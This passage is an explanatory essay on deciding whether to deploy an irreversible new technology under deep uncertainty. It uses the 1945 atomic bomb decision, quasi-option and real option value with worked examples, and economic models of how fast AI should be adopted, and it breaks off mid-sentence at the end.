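# Deciding whether to use an unprecedented technology: irreversibility, option value and the atomic decision of 1945

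## Choosing before a technology's consequences are known

In June 1945 the Interim Committee, a mainly civilian body that advised United States Secretary of War Henry Stimson on the atomic bomb, asked four physicists how the country should first use the new weapon. Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who made up the committee's Scientific Panel, replied on 16 June, a month before the first test of an atomic bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), planners were considering six options that spring, including tactical use in an invasion of Japan, a demonstration before observers, and an attack on a city with or without warning. The panel's reply, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), reported that opinions among scientists on the project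 ranged from a purely technical demonstration (an explosion before witnesses, with no attack on a city) to whatever military use would best induce surrender. The four added that they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems the weapon raised.

The decision whether to use the atomic bomb in 1945 is one case of a general problem. People sometimes have to choose whether to use, demonstrate, test or hold back a new technology before they know what it will do, and some of those choices can't be undone. Releasing a genetically modified organism or publishing a powerful AI model can pose the same problem. Most of the terms used to discuss it come from economics, and others come from environmental law and the study of technology policy.

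### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The usual distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. An insurer cannot tell which houses will burn next year but can estimate how many will, and so can set a premium. He used "uncertainty", which economists now call Knightian uncertainty, for situations so nearly unique that nobody can assemble such a group.

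John Maynard Keynes drew the line between risk and uncertainty in much the same place as Knight. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense and that even the weather is only moderately so, but he saw no scientific basis for any calculable probability about the prospect of a European war or the date at which a new invention would become obsolete. Both men saw that people act anyway. Knight conceded that the distinction may make no difference to conduct in a single, isolated decision, since a person turns an opinion into something like odds and acts on it. Keynes thought the need to decide compels people to behave as if they had made a proper calculation, though whether they should is still disputed.

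Deep uncertainty is a wider term because it covers disagreement as well as ignorance. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organisation RAND, applies the term where experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities to put into it, or the value to place on the outcomes. Climate policy is a common example. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) cited projections of warming by 2100 that ranged from 1.8 to 4.0 °C. Even for a fixed rise of 3 °C, the damage was disputed, partly because nobody knew how well societies would adapt. People also disagree about how much weight to give to harms to later generations.

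The choice of 1945 fits this description better than it fits Knight's. There was no record of atomic attacks from which to estimate odds, and there was also no agreed account of what would make Japan's government surrender. The scientists also had different aims, a disagreement that better statistics would not have settled. Compton and colleagues reported that those who favoured a demonstration hoped to outlaw atomic weapons, while others cared more about preventing war than about eliminating this one weapon.

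### What makes a step irreversible

Every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. Sunstein, a legal scholar, notes that an afternoon of tennis uses up hours that a person could have worked, and that a five-year delay in drilling for oil means five years without the oil. He uses these examples to show that the word needs a narrower meaning, and he offers two. In the first, a step is irreversible if it closes off choices that people may want later, once they know more. In the second, a loss is irreversible if it is distinctive in kind, like the extinction of a species, and other goods do not replace what is lost. He argues that a single scale of value misdescribes such things, not that they are infinitely valuable.

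Researchers often use the terms "irreversibility" and "reversibility" without defining them. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of the terms, of which only about a quarter defined them. The review distinguishes a categorical sense, in which reversal is impossible, from a relative sense, in which a change is permanent on the timescales that concern people but might reverse over longer ones.

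Decisions about technology can be irreversible to different degrees. An irreversible step is one that people cannot undo later, or could undo only with so much difficulty or expense that they will not. Death is physically impossible to undo. Most business investment comes close to being prohibitively expensive to undo, as Pindyck (1990) points out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, because a firm cannot get back what it has spent.

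Revealing that a technology is possible is also irreversible, since people can lock up a document or scrap a prototype but cannot make others forget what they have learned. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago applied this reasoning to the bomb in their *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report. They argued that physicists abroad already knew the underlying science, so the United States could not keep the weapon to itself for more than a few years. Without international control, they argued, an arms race would follow the first revelation that America had it. By this reasoning, a demonstration and an attack on a city would both irreversibly reveal that the bomb worked, but the attack would also kill the people who lived there.

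### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open. Sunstein illustrates it with an investor who buys land known to hold gold. Mining may cost too much today, but the owner can start if the cost falls, and that possibility is worth paying for even if the mine never opens. Firms face a similar choice when they can postpone a project. Pindyck notes that they cannot recover the money once they commit it, but they can learn more about prices and costs by waiting. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra value that comes from expecting to learn before choosing.

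The idea applies to the bomb because the United States could hold back in early August 1945 and still attack in September, but it could not undo an attack.

Option value can favour early action as well as delay. Sunstein observes that greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Waiting for more research before any large spending on climate change, as some people have favoured, may therefore close off choices, and early cuts in emissions may preserve them. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the precaution as a premium that people pay to freeze the status quo while they acquire information. The premium is worthwhile only if the status quo can be frozen, and in a war or a warming climate it cannot be frozen completely.

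### The dilemma of control

Waiting for information has another drawback when the information comes from using the technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

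According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, little is known about a new technology's effects early on because the technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only as people build it into products, deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The same process makes the technology hard to dislodge, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

Collingridge preferred decisions that people can correct. He defined the control cost of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken, and he advised choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody can estimate the control cost in advance. He also favoured keeping several technical options alive. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and traced them through cases such as nuclear power, high-rise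 building and the American space shuttle. Flexibility can cost more, since large inflexible systems are often cheaper to run once they work. Genus and Stirling also report a criticism that Collingridge's dilemma divides a technology's life too simply into early and late, neglecting the middle of development, when designers and outsiders can still work out together what a technology is for.

The bomb does not fit neatly into a theory about technologies that spread gradually. Its physical effects would be clear within hours of its first use, but its effects on relations between states would take years to appear, and by then no government could withdraw the knowledge that it worked.

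### What the choice turns on

Any decision about whether to use a technology before its consequences are known depends on what people can undo afterwards, what they will learn and how, what they would lose by waiting, and who else can act.

An attack on a city in 1945 could not be undone. A test in the desert could show whether the device worked and how large the explosion was, but not how the Japanese government would respond. Delay was also harmful because the war went on. Teaching American History's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* says that conventional bombs levelled nearly 16 square miles of Tokyo and killed 90,000 people on the night of 9–10 March. The fighting on Okinawa lasted into June, and planning for an invasion of Japan continued. As for whether other countries could build a bomb, *The Interim Committee Report* says that a meeting with industrialists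 on 1 June strengthened the committee's belief that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in plants for making bombs.

Waiting to use a new technology is worth little if decision-makers would learn nothing in the meantime. They have more room to wait with a lead of several years over a rival than with a lead of several weeks. If people are dying every day, those deaths can outweigh both considerations, depending on how long the wait would be and whether the technology would really end the killing.

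### The events of 1945

Ninety-seven days passed between the Interim Committee's first meeting and Japan's surrender.

- **Early spring.** General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb, set up a Target Committee to advise on its military use.
- **7 May.** Germany surrendered. The war against Japan continued.
- **9 May.** The Interim Committee met for the first time. Stimson had founded it with the approval of President Harry Truman and took the chair, with his assistant George Harrison as alternate. The other members were Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton (Arthur's brother), all three leading organisers of wartime science; Ralph Bard of the Navy; William Clayton of the State Department; and James Byrnes, Truman's representative and soon his Secretary of State. The official remit quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science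 & History covered wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research and legislation. It did not mention the use of the bomb in war, on which the committee nevertheless came to advise.
- **10 May.** The Target Committee proposed Kyoto, Hiroshima, Yokohama, Kokura Arsenal and Niigata as targets. Stimson refused to have Kyoto bombed.
- **31 May and 1 June.** The committee met with the Scientific Panel and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and the next day with the industrialists. It recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Stimson told Truman on 6 June.
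- **11 June.** A committee of Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck completed its memorandum. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted *The Franck Report* (1945), later credited its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan to Franck and to another physicist, Leo Szilard.
- **16 June.** The Scientific Panel replied to the question about first use and came down on the side of direct military use, meaning an attack on a target in Japan without a prior demonstration.
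- **18 June.** Truman discussed the war against Japan with his military chiefs at the White House.
- **21 June.** The Interim Committee sided with the Panel, according to *The Manhattan Project*. On 2 July Stimson outlined peace terms for Japan to Truman.
- **16 July.** The Manhattan Project exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, in the Trinity test.
- **26 July.** The United States, Britain and China called on Japan to surrender, in a declaration issued from the Allied conference at Potsdam, near Berlin.
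- **6 August.** An American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.
- **9 August.** The Soviet Union entered the war against Japan, and the United States bombed Nagasaki.
- **14 August.** Japan surrendered. Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* names the naval blockade and the Soviet entry, alongside the two bombs, among the causes.

### How developers release an AI model

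Deploying an AI model means putting it to use outside the setting where it was built, and a developer can do this gradually. First, a computer trains the model by adjusting its parameters, or weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well on large amounts of data. The developer and sometimes outside specialists then test what the model can do and how it can go wrong. Under limited access, selected organisations use the model on computers that the developer controls. General access opens it to the public, usually through an app or a connection for other companies' software. Moving through successively wider groups, with a decision at each step, is called staged release. As long as only the developer holds the weights, it can restrict the model or switch it off, although it cannot undo harm that users have already done. If the developer publishes the weights,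 anyone can copy the model, run it privately and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

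## The value of waiting before an irreversible step

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that someone who faces an irreversible choice and expects to know more later has a reason to wait that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. The argument does not depend on a dislike of risk. Claude Henry reached the same result in the same year. Michael Hanemann later restated it in simpler notation, and economists often call it the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann analysis.

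### A choice over two periods

Suppose a government owns a tract of wild land. It can develop the land now, develop it later or leave it wild. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) write d₁ = 1 if the government develops in the first period and d₁ = 0 if it waits. Development is permanent, so land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The government knows B₁, the benefit in the first period. B₂, the benefit in the second period, depends on whether the land is wild or developed by then and on an unknown quantity θ, such as the medical worth of a plant that grows only there.

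The value of each choice depends on whether the government will learn θ before it has to choose again. V∗ is the value of a choice when the government expects to learn nothing, and V̂ is the value when it expects to learn θ between the two periods. E is an average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities.

- Develop now, with or without learning: V̂(1) = V∗(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
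- Wait without learning: V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}
- Wait with learning: V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

If the government develops at once, learning has no value because it can't change what happens to the land. If it waits, the two formulas differ only in the order of "E" and "max". A government that learns nothing has to pick the use of the land that is better on average, while one that learns θ can pick the better use for each value of θ, and the average is taken afterwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the best outcomes is never lower than the best average outcome, so V̂(0) is at least as large as V∗(0). The difference between them is the quasi-option value.

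The prospect of learning therefore raises the value of waiting without changing the value of acting now. It can turn a project that the government should start today into one it should postpone, but never the reverse.

Even a risk-neutral decision-maker, who regards an even chance of 20 or nothing as equal to a certain 10, should follow this reasoning. The government in the model maximises an average, and it waits because it can develop the land later but cannot undo development. If the news is bad, it can leave the land alone, and if the news is good, it has lost only one period of development. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, contrasts this value of waiting with an older concept that economists also called option value, which depended on risk aversion and could be negative.

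Fisher and Hanemann also assume that what the government learns does not depend on whether it develops the land, because researchers find out what a wild species is worth by studying its properties, not by clearing its habitat. The assumption fails for a technology whose harms show up only in use.

### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a new technology. Suppose a technology is harmful with probability 0.2. Each period of use yields +10 if it is safe and −30 if it is harmful, and not using it yields nothing. There are two periods, a gain next period counts as much as a gain today, and nobody can withdraw the technology after deploying it. One period of use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average.

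| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy now for good | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, learn whether it is harmful, deploy only if safe | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Waiting for full information has an expected value of 8, compared with 4 for deploying now and 0 for never deploying. If the decision-maker waits, there is an 80% chance of learning that the technology is safe and collecting 10 in the second period. Otherwise the decision-maker shelves it and loses nothing. An analyst who compared only deploying now with never deploying would leave out the option to wait and recommend deployment.

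The quasi-option value is 8 − 2 = 6. It also equals 0.2 × 30, the average second-period loss that the decision-maker avoids by knowing. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes this quantity as a shadow tax on early action, the amount by which the immediate benefit must exceed its usual threshold to justify acting at once. Here deploying now brings 2 in the first period, which is less than the tax of 6.

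An analyst can choose without knowing the exact probability of harm. With these payoffs, deploying now has a positive expected value if that probability is below 25 per cent, but it is better than waiting with full learning only if the probability is below one in seven, or about 14 per cent. Between 14 and 25 per cent, an analyst who ignores learning would deploy when waiting is better.

Learning can also be incomplete. Suppose that a study would detect half of all harmful technologies and never classify a safe one as harmful. Waiting for it is worth 5, compared with 4 from deploying now. If the study would detect fewer than one harmful technology in three, deploying now is better. If the decision-maker would deploy whatever the study found, the study has no value. Graham-Tomasi makes this point about development in general, arguing that the prospect of learning matters only if the decision-maker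 could find out that the early choice was wrong. If a technology yielded +1 in the bad case and +10 in the good one, its payoff would be uncertain, but no one would gain by waiting to learn it.

Impatience also weakens the case for waiting. In the worked example, deploying now is better if a gain next period is worth less than a third of the same gain today. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) gives a less extreme example. A project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing with equal probability, so starting it today is worth 1 on average. Waiting to learn the payoff is better only if a gain next period is worth more than two-thirds of the same gain today.

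### Real option value and quasi-option value

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treated a firm's opportunity to invest as similar to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests gives up its option. They measured the gain from being free to choose when to commit, compared with having to decide now or never. This literature calls that gain real option value.

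In the worked example, someone who can choose the date waits for the information and gets 8, while someone who must decide now or never deploys and gets 4. The real option value is therefore 8 − 4 = 4, and the quasi-option value is 6. The difference of −2 is the change in value from postponement alone, since waiting without learning anything gives 2 and deploying now gives 4.

The distinction matters when someone must decide how much to pay for information. A company that would otherwise deploy the technology today should pay at most 4 for the chance to wait for a full study. If it took the quasi-option value of 6 as its limit and paid 5, it would end up with 3, which is less than it would have had by deploying. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds for someone who is going to wait anyway, which is why Fisher and Hanemann call it a conditional value of information.

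Deploying now can be the best choice even when the quasi-option value is positive. If the probability of harm in the example is lowered to 0.1, deploying now is worth 12, waiting without learning is worth 6, and waiting with learning is worth 9. The quasi-option value is 3, but the decision-maker should still deploy now. The real option value is zero because being free to choose the date adds nothing for someone who would choose today anyway.

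Traeger shows how to reach the same decision using either real option value or quasi-option value. A decision-maker who uses real option value should wait if it is positive, and otherwise follow the ordinary rule of going ahead when expected benefits exceed costs. One who uses quasi-option value has to add what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the value of still being able to go ahead later without having learned anything, and wait if the sum exceeds the project's net value today. In the original example, 6 + 2 is more than 4, so it is better to wait. With the lower probability of harm, 3 + 6 is less than 12, so it is better not to. Traeger considers real option value the simpler rule, but thinks quasi-option value is more useful for seeing how much of the result comes from learning and how much is lost by delaying.

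Dixit and Pindyck's example has the same structure. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. With interest at 10 per cent, building now is worth $600, committing now to build next year is worth $545, and waiting to see the price before deciding is worth $773. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calculates both measures from these figures, giving the real option value as $173 and the quasi-option value as $227.

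Economists have confused the two measures partly because both involve an irreversible step, an uncertain payoff and information that arrives over time. Neither measure can be negative, and writers on each often call it simply "option value". In 1997 Fisher, who helped originate quasi-option value, argued that the two were formally equivalent. He hoped that environmental economists could then borrow results from the much larger literature on investment and finance.

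The worked example shows a gap in Fisher's proof. He calculated the value of the better choice, acting now or waiting, first with learning and then without it. He then subtracted the second value from the first and cancelled the terms they had in common. With the numbers above, the correct subtraction is max(4, 8) − max(4, 2) = 4. Cancelling as Fisher did amounts to assuming that waiting is better in both cases, and gives 8 − 2 = 6.

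In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate pointed out flaws in Fisher's proof that the two values are equivalent. They split real option value into the quasi-option value, which comes from new information, and a part that comes from postponement alone. According to a 2015 finance paper, Fisher conceded in 2005 that the measures coincide only in special cases.

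Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, found that each side had overlooked the case the other had in mind. The two measures differ, as Mensink and Requate had argued, if someone who expected no new information would act now, but they can be equal if that person would have held back anyway. If the probability of harm in the example rises to 0.4, deploying without more information is worse than doing nothing. Waiting with learning is then worth 6, and both option values are 6.

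Writers still define "quasi-option value" differently. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes that some analysts use the term for the difference in value between waiting with learning and holding back for ever. In the original example that difference is 8. The chapter recommends subtracting the value of the better of the two immediate commitments instead, which gives 4, the same as Dixit and Pindyck's measure. The quasi-option value of a single decision can therefore be 8, 6 or 4, depending on the writer.

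### Estimates from real decisions

Fisher and Hanemann estimated quasi-option value for a case in Mexico, where botanists had found a perennial wild relative of maize in the mountains of Jalisco. Clearing the land would have destroyed the plant. Using mostly hypothetical figures, they assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the land would lead to cheaper maize, with a benefit of up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would bring a benefit of up to $7 billion. On average, future development was worth about four times as much as future preservation, $3.11 billion against $0.76 billion. Even so, the quasi-option value was $328 million, so clearing the land at once made sense only if the immediate benefit exceeded that of preservation by more than this amount.

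Estimates from actual decisions are scarce. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), which found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified conserving more of them. The effect was much smaller than that of more ordinary questions, such as how to count benefits to people in other countries. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found a high value for waiting in a survey at Clear Lake in Iowa. They studied what residents would pay for cleaner water, and how much compensation they would want for committing immediately instead of taking another year to learn about the benefits. The compensation was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay on average. The sample had only 158 people, and answers about hypothetical payments are weaker evidence than actual spending, so the result does not establish that waiting is usually worth so much.

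### When the choice is a matter of degree

The proof above covers a choice between acting fully and not acting. Many decisions are instead about how much to do, such as how many people should receive a new drug or how much of a forest a company may cut. Graham-Tomasi proved that if each additional hectare brings a smaller benefit than the one before, a decision-maker who expects to learn should still develop less land in the first period. But Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, cautioned that some conclusions about all-or-nothing choices need changing when development can take any level, and for some problems the prospect of learning justifies doing more now.

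Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a condition for determining whether the prospect of learning raises or lowers the first choice. Let x be the amount someone does in the first period, and let π be the probabilities they will assign, at the start of the second period, to the possible states of the world. J(x, π) is the best expected result then available. The choice of x depends on the slope of J with respect to x, which is the rate at which doing more now changes that result.

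Better information spreads the possible values of π more widely around the same average, because strong evidence moves beliefs further. If the slope is a concave function of π, this spreading lowers the slope's average, by Jensen's inequality, so the person should do less now. If the slope is convex, its average rises and the person should do more. If it is neither, the condition does not determine whether the person should do more or less.

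The prospect of learning can favour less caution, even when a step is irreversible. Take a hypothetical island with two towns and 30 units of stored water. In the coming dry season, one town's wells will fail, and that town will need 10 units to survive. The islanders must pipe the water before the wells fail. If they cannot learn which town it will be by then, they must keep 20 units and send 10 to each, which leaves 10 to use now. If they expect a reliable forecast before they pipe the water, they need to keep only 10 units and can use 20 now. Using water is irreversible, but the prospect of learning doubles the amount they can safely use because they will be able to send the reserve to the town that needs it.

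The island and the wild land differ in who benefits most from information. Only a government that has kept its land wild can act on what it learns. On the island, those who have kept only 10 units depend on a forecast, while those who have kept 20 have no use for it. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, argue that expected learning favours caution in more cases than economists had generally recognised. They also stress that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a problem can fail it and still favour caution. But they found that the effect breaks down when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are unwilling to accept much less in one period in exchange for more in another. The towns' rigid need for water is an extreme case of this.

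### When precaution is irreversible too

Precaution can use up resources that nobody can get back. Sunstein observed that cutting emissions early can preserve choices, but the OECD points out that a country cannot recover what it spends on the cuts. The money is gone even if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait for better science before spending it. The prospect of learning more is also a reason to postpone the emissions, but no country can postpone both. Charles Kolstad, Alistair and David Ulph, and Pindyck are among the economists who have studied this conflict between two irreversibilities.

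Small changes in the numbers can decide which irreversibility matters more. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a hazard already exists. If it does, it causes damage of 30 in each of two periods unless there is a safeguard. The safeguard has an unrecoverable cost of 5 and prevents all damage once it is in place. Waiting until the second period to learn whether the hazard exists brings expected damage of 6 in the first period and a one-in-five chance of having to spend 5 after all. The expected total is 7, so building the safeguard now for 5 is better.

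Now suppose that the hazard starts slowly and does damage of only 10 in the first period. Waiting is then the better choice, with an expected loss of 3, made up of 2 in damage and 1 in spending. The prospect of learning is a reason to delay the precaution here, because if no information were on the way, it would still be right to build the safeguard at once. Going without it would lead to an average loss of 8 over the two periods.

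The same conflict arises when precaution can lead to deaths. If the technology in the earlier example were a medicine, people who could have benefited from it might die during the waiting period. The calculation already includes those deaths in the value of using a safe technology for one period. Their permanence adds no further option value, because option value depends on which choices remain open, not on how regrettable a loss is. The number of deaths does affect the result, because it changes the value of using the technology during that period. If a safe technology yielded 20 per period instead of 10 and everything else stayed the same, deploying now would be worth 20 and waiting with full learning would be worth 16.

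### Whether the option will still be there

In the worked example, waiting with full learning is worth 8 only if deployment is certain to remain possible in the second period. Funding may run out, the need may pass, or a rival may act first. If the chance that deployment remains possible is one in two, waiting with full learning is worth 4, the same as deploying now. If the chance is lower, waiting is worth less than deploying now.

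The decision-maker must also be able to say no later. If an organisation postpones deployment for a study but has already promised the product to customers and spent its budget on the launch, it will deploy whatever the study finds. Waiting is then worth 2, the same as if it had learned nothing. Deploying at the start would have been worth 4, and waiting while still free to cancel would have been worth more.

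## Learning by waiting and learning by use

The case for waiting in the worked example depended on a study that could reveal the harm while nobody was using the technology. Such a study is an example of learning with time, which means finding out about a technology's harms by study, testing or waiting, without using it widely. Learning by use means finding out about the harms only by using the technology in the world.

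Economists have given opposite advice on how fast society should adopt AI, largely because they made different assumptions about how society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assumed that society learns as time passes, and concluded that adoption should start slowly. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied that if society can learn only by adopting the technology, learning is generally a reason to adopt it faster.

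### A disaster that time would reveal

Acemoglu and Lensman describe an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. After a disaster, every sector still using the technology suffers damages each year. The damages are larger in some sectors than in others, and they grow with the technology's quality because people can do more harm by misusing a more capable technology. A sector may also be unable to switch back. For example, schools that had adopted language models might not be able to give them up even after discovering that the models harmed learning.

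Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a constant rate, so each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. Acemoglu and Lensman start from a probability of 20 per cent and assume that a disaster, if it is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability after t quiet years is

μ(t) = 0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

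which is about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40.

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected loss from being trapped with a harmful technology. Acemoglu and Lensman turn this comparison into a threshold, L. Sectors whose damages would be below L should use the new technology, and the others should wait:

(L − α)/(ρ − g_N) = (α − r)/(μλη) − r/(ρ − g_O)

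α is the new technology's output per unit of quality, r is the old technology's quality divided by the new one's, and ρ is the discount rate. The new technology improves at the yearly rate g_N and the old one at g_O. The disaster's arrival rate is λ, and η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back, so μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves a given sector unable to switch back. As years without a disaster lower μ and progress lowers r, the threshold rises and more sectors switch.

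In the paper's numerical example, the discount rate is 4 per cent, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and the two technologies start out equally good. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back after a disaster, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The initial probability of disaster is 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because Acemoglu and Lensman also wanted to cover lesser disasters. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

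At the lower growth rate, switching in year 30 adds 0.165 to a sector's output that year, where 1 is its yearly output with the new technology. If damages would be 1.5 times output, the expected loss is about 0.10 and the sector should switch. If they would be three times output, the expected loss is about 0.24 and it should wait. Solving for the threshold between switching and waiting in every year shows that switching is uneven over time. The first sectors switch after about 18 years, half have switched by year 35, and the rest follow within another eight years.

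### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

When the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year, the first sectors switch sooner, after about 9 years, because it pulls ahead of the old technology more quickly. Adoption then slows. By about year 22, roughly 7 per cent of sectors have switched at either growth rate, and the most dangerous sectors do not switch until year 59.

These sectors wait longer because a trapped sector suffers damages that grow along with the technology. At a discount rate ρ, a yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows at rate g has a present value of 1/(ρ − g). This is about 71 when growth is 2.6 per cent and 500 when it is 3.8 per cent, about seven times as much. The faster-growing technology would also bring far greater benefits, but most of them lie in the distant future, so delaying adoption by a few years loses little of them.

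The comparison depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. If the discount rate is 5 per cent instead of 4 and nothing else changes, the order reverses, and full adoption takes about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors whose damages would be smaller than their output. Their warning to interpret the results with caution applies particularly to this one.

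### Firms and the regulatory sandbox

Firms adopt too early in this model because they count only the damages they would bear. In one of the paper's examples, private damages are the square root of the damages to society, so a firm that would do damage of 4 acts as if the damage were 2. All firms switch by about year 31 instead of year 43 with the lower growth rate, and by about year 40 instead of year 59 with the higher rate.

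Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax on each sector, equal to the expected damage its firms ignore, would correct both the timing and the order of adoption, but the government would need detailed information to set it. A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption but cannot change which firms go first.

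They propose a regulatory sandbox as an alternative. Sectors that could do only limited damage may use the technology freely, while the government bars the others from using it until a set date. In the model, some such sandbox is always better than no regulation, as long as firms in every sector ignore part of the damage. The regulator still has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn nothing extra from the sectors inside this sandbox. A disaster comes on the same date however many sectors have adopted the technology. Even if none has, and the disaster harms nobody, everyone still learns of the danger. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. They accept that people may also learn from early adoption, which could justify trying the technology in a few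 sectors.

### A harm that only use would reveal

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed that assumption. In his model a regulator chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d. The initial probability that it is harmful is μ. If it is harmful and the regulator adopts a share x of the possible total in the first period, the chance of discovering the harm is also x, so the regulator can learn only by allowing some use. For example, if half of the potential users adopt a technology with a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, and no harm appears, the probability that it is harmful falls to about 11 per cent.

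Gans calls the alternative "lab learning". He thinks it works well for medicines, buildings and many physical products, where the process under study is much the same in the laboratory as outside. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. For example, generative AI may make school assessment harder and so demotivate students, but over time it may also give them new and personalised ways to learn. A laboratory study can find the direct effect but miss how students and schools adapt. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by Economic Policy, the journal that published the paper, describes the argument for precaution as "turned on its head" in such cases.

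### The same technology under both assumptions

The worked example fits this model if b = 10, d = 40 and μ = 0.2. A harmful technology then yields 10 − 40 = −30 per period. The best choice in the first period depends on whether adoption is reversible and on how the regulator learns.

| | Learning comes with time | Learning comes only by use |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Use fully now: 10 | Use fully now: 10 |
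| Adoption is irreversible | Wait: 8 | Adopt two-thirds now: about 4.67 |

If adoption is reversible, full use brings 2 on average in the first period. The regulator then knows whether the technology is harmful and can withdraw it if so, which makes the second period worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Learning from study instead of use would give the same 8, so holding back would only lose the 2 from the first period.

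If adoption is irreversible but time reveals the harm, the choice is the same as in the original example, and waiting is better.

If adoption is irreversible and only use reveals the harm, the regulator has to risk some damage to learn anything. Adopting a share x brings 2x in the first period. If the technology is safe, the regulator moves to full use and gains 10. If it is harmful, there is a chance x that the regulator finds out and stops at x, losing 30x, and a chance 1 − x that it finds out nothing, expands and loses 30. The total is

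2x + 8 − 6(x² + 1 − x) = 2 + 8x − 6x²

This is highest when x is two-thirds. As in the original example, immediate full use is worth 4 and waiting without learning is worth 2.

The two answers differ even more under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that half of adopters cannot switch back. Full use at once is then worth 7 under either kind of learning. Waiting is worth 8 if learning comes with time and 2 if it comes only by use, and no partial adoption does better than the best of these choices. The regulator should therefore use the technology nowhere in the first period if it expects to learn with time, and everywhere if it expects to learn only by use.

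Some formulas in the January 2024 draft of Gans's paper do not follow from the objective functions printed with them. With δ as the discount factor, which is 1 in the example, the best share to adopt when adoption is irreversible is

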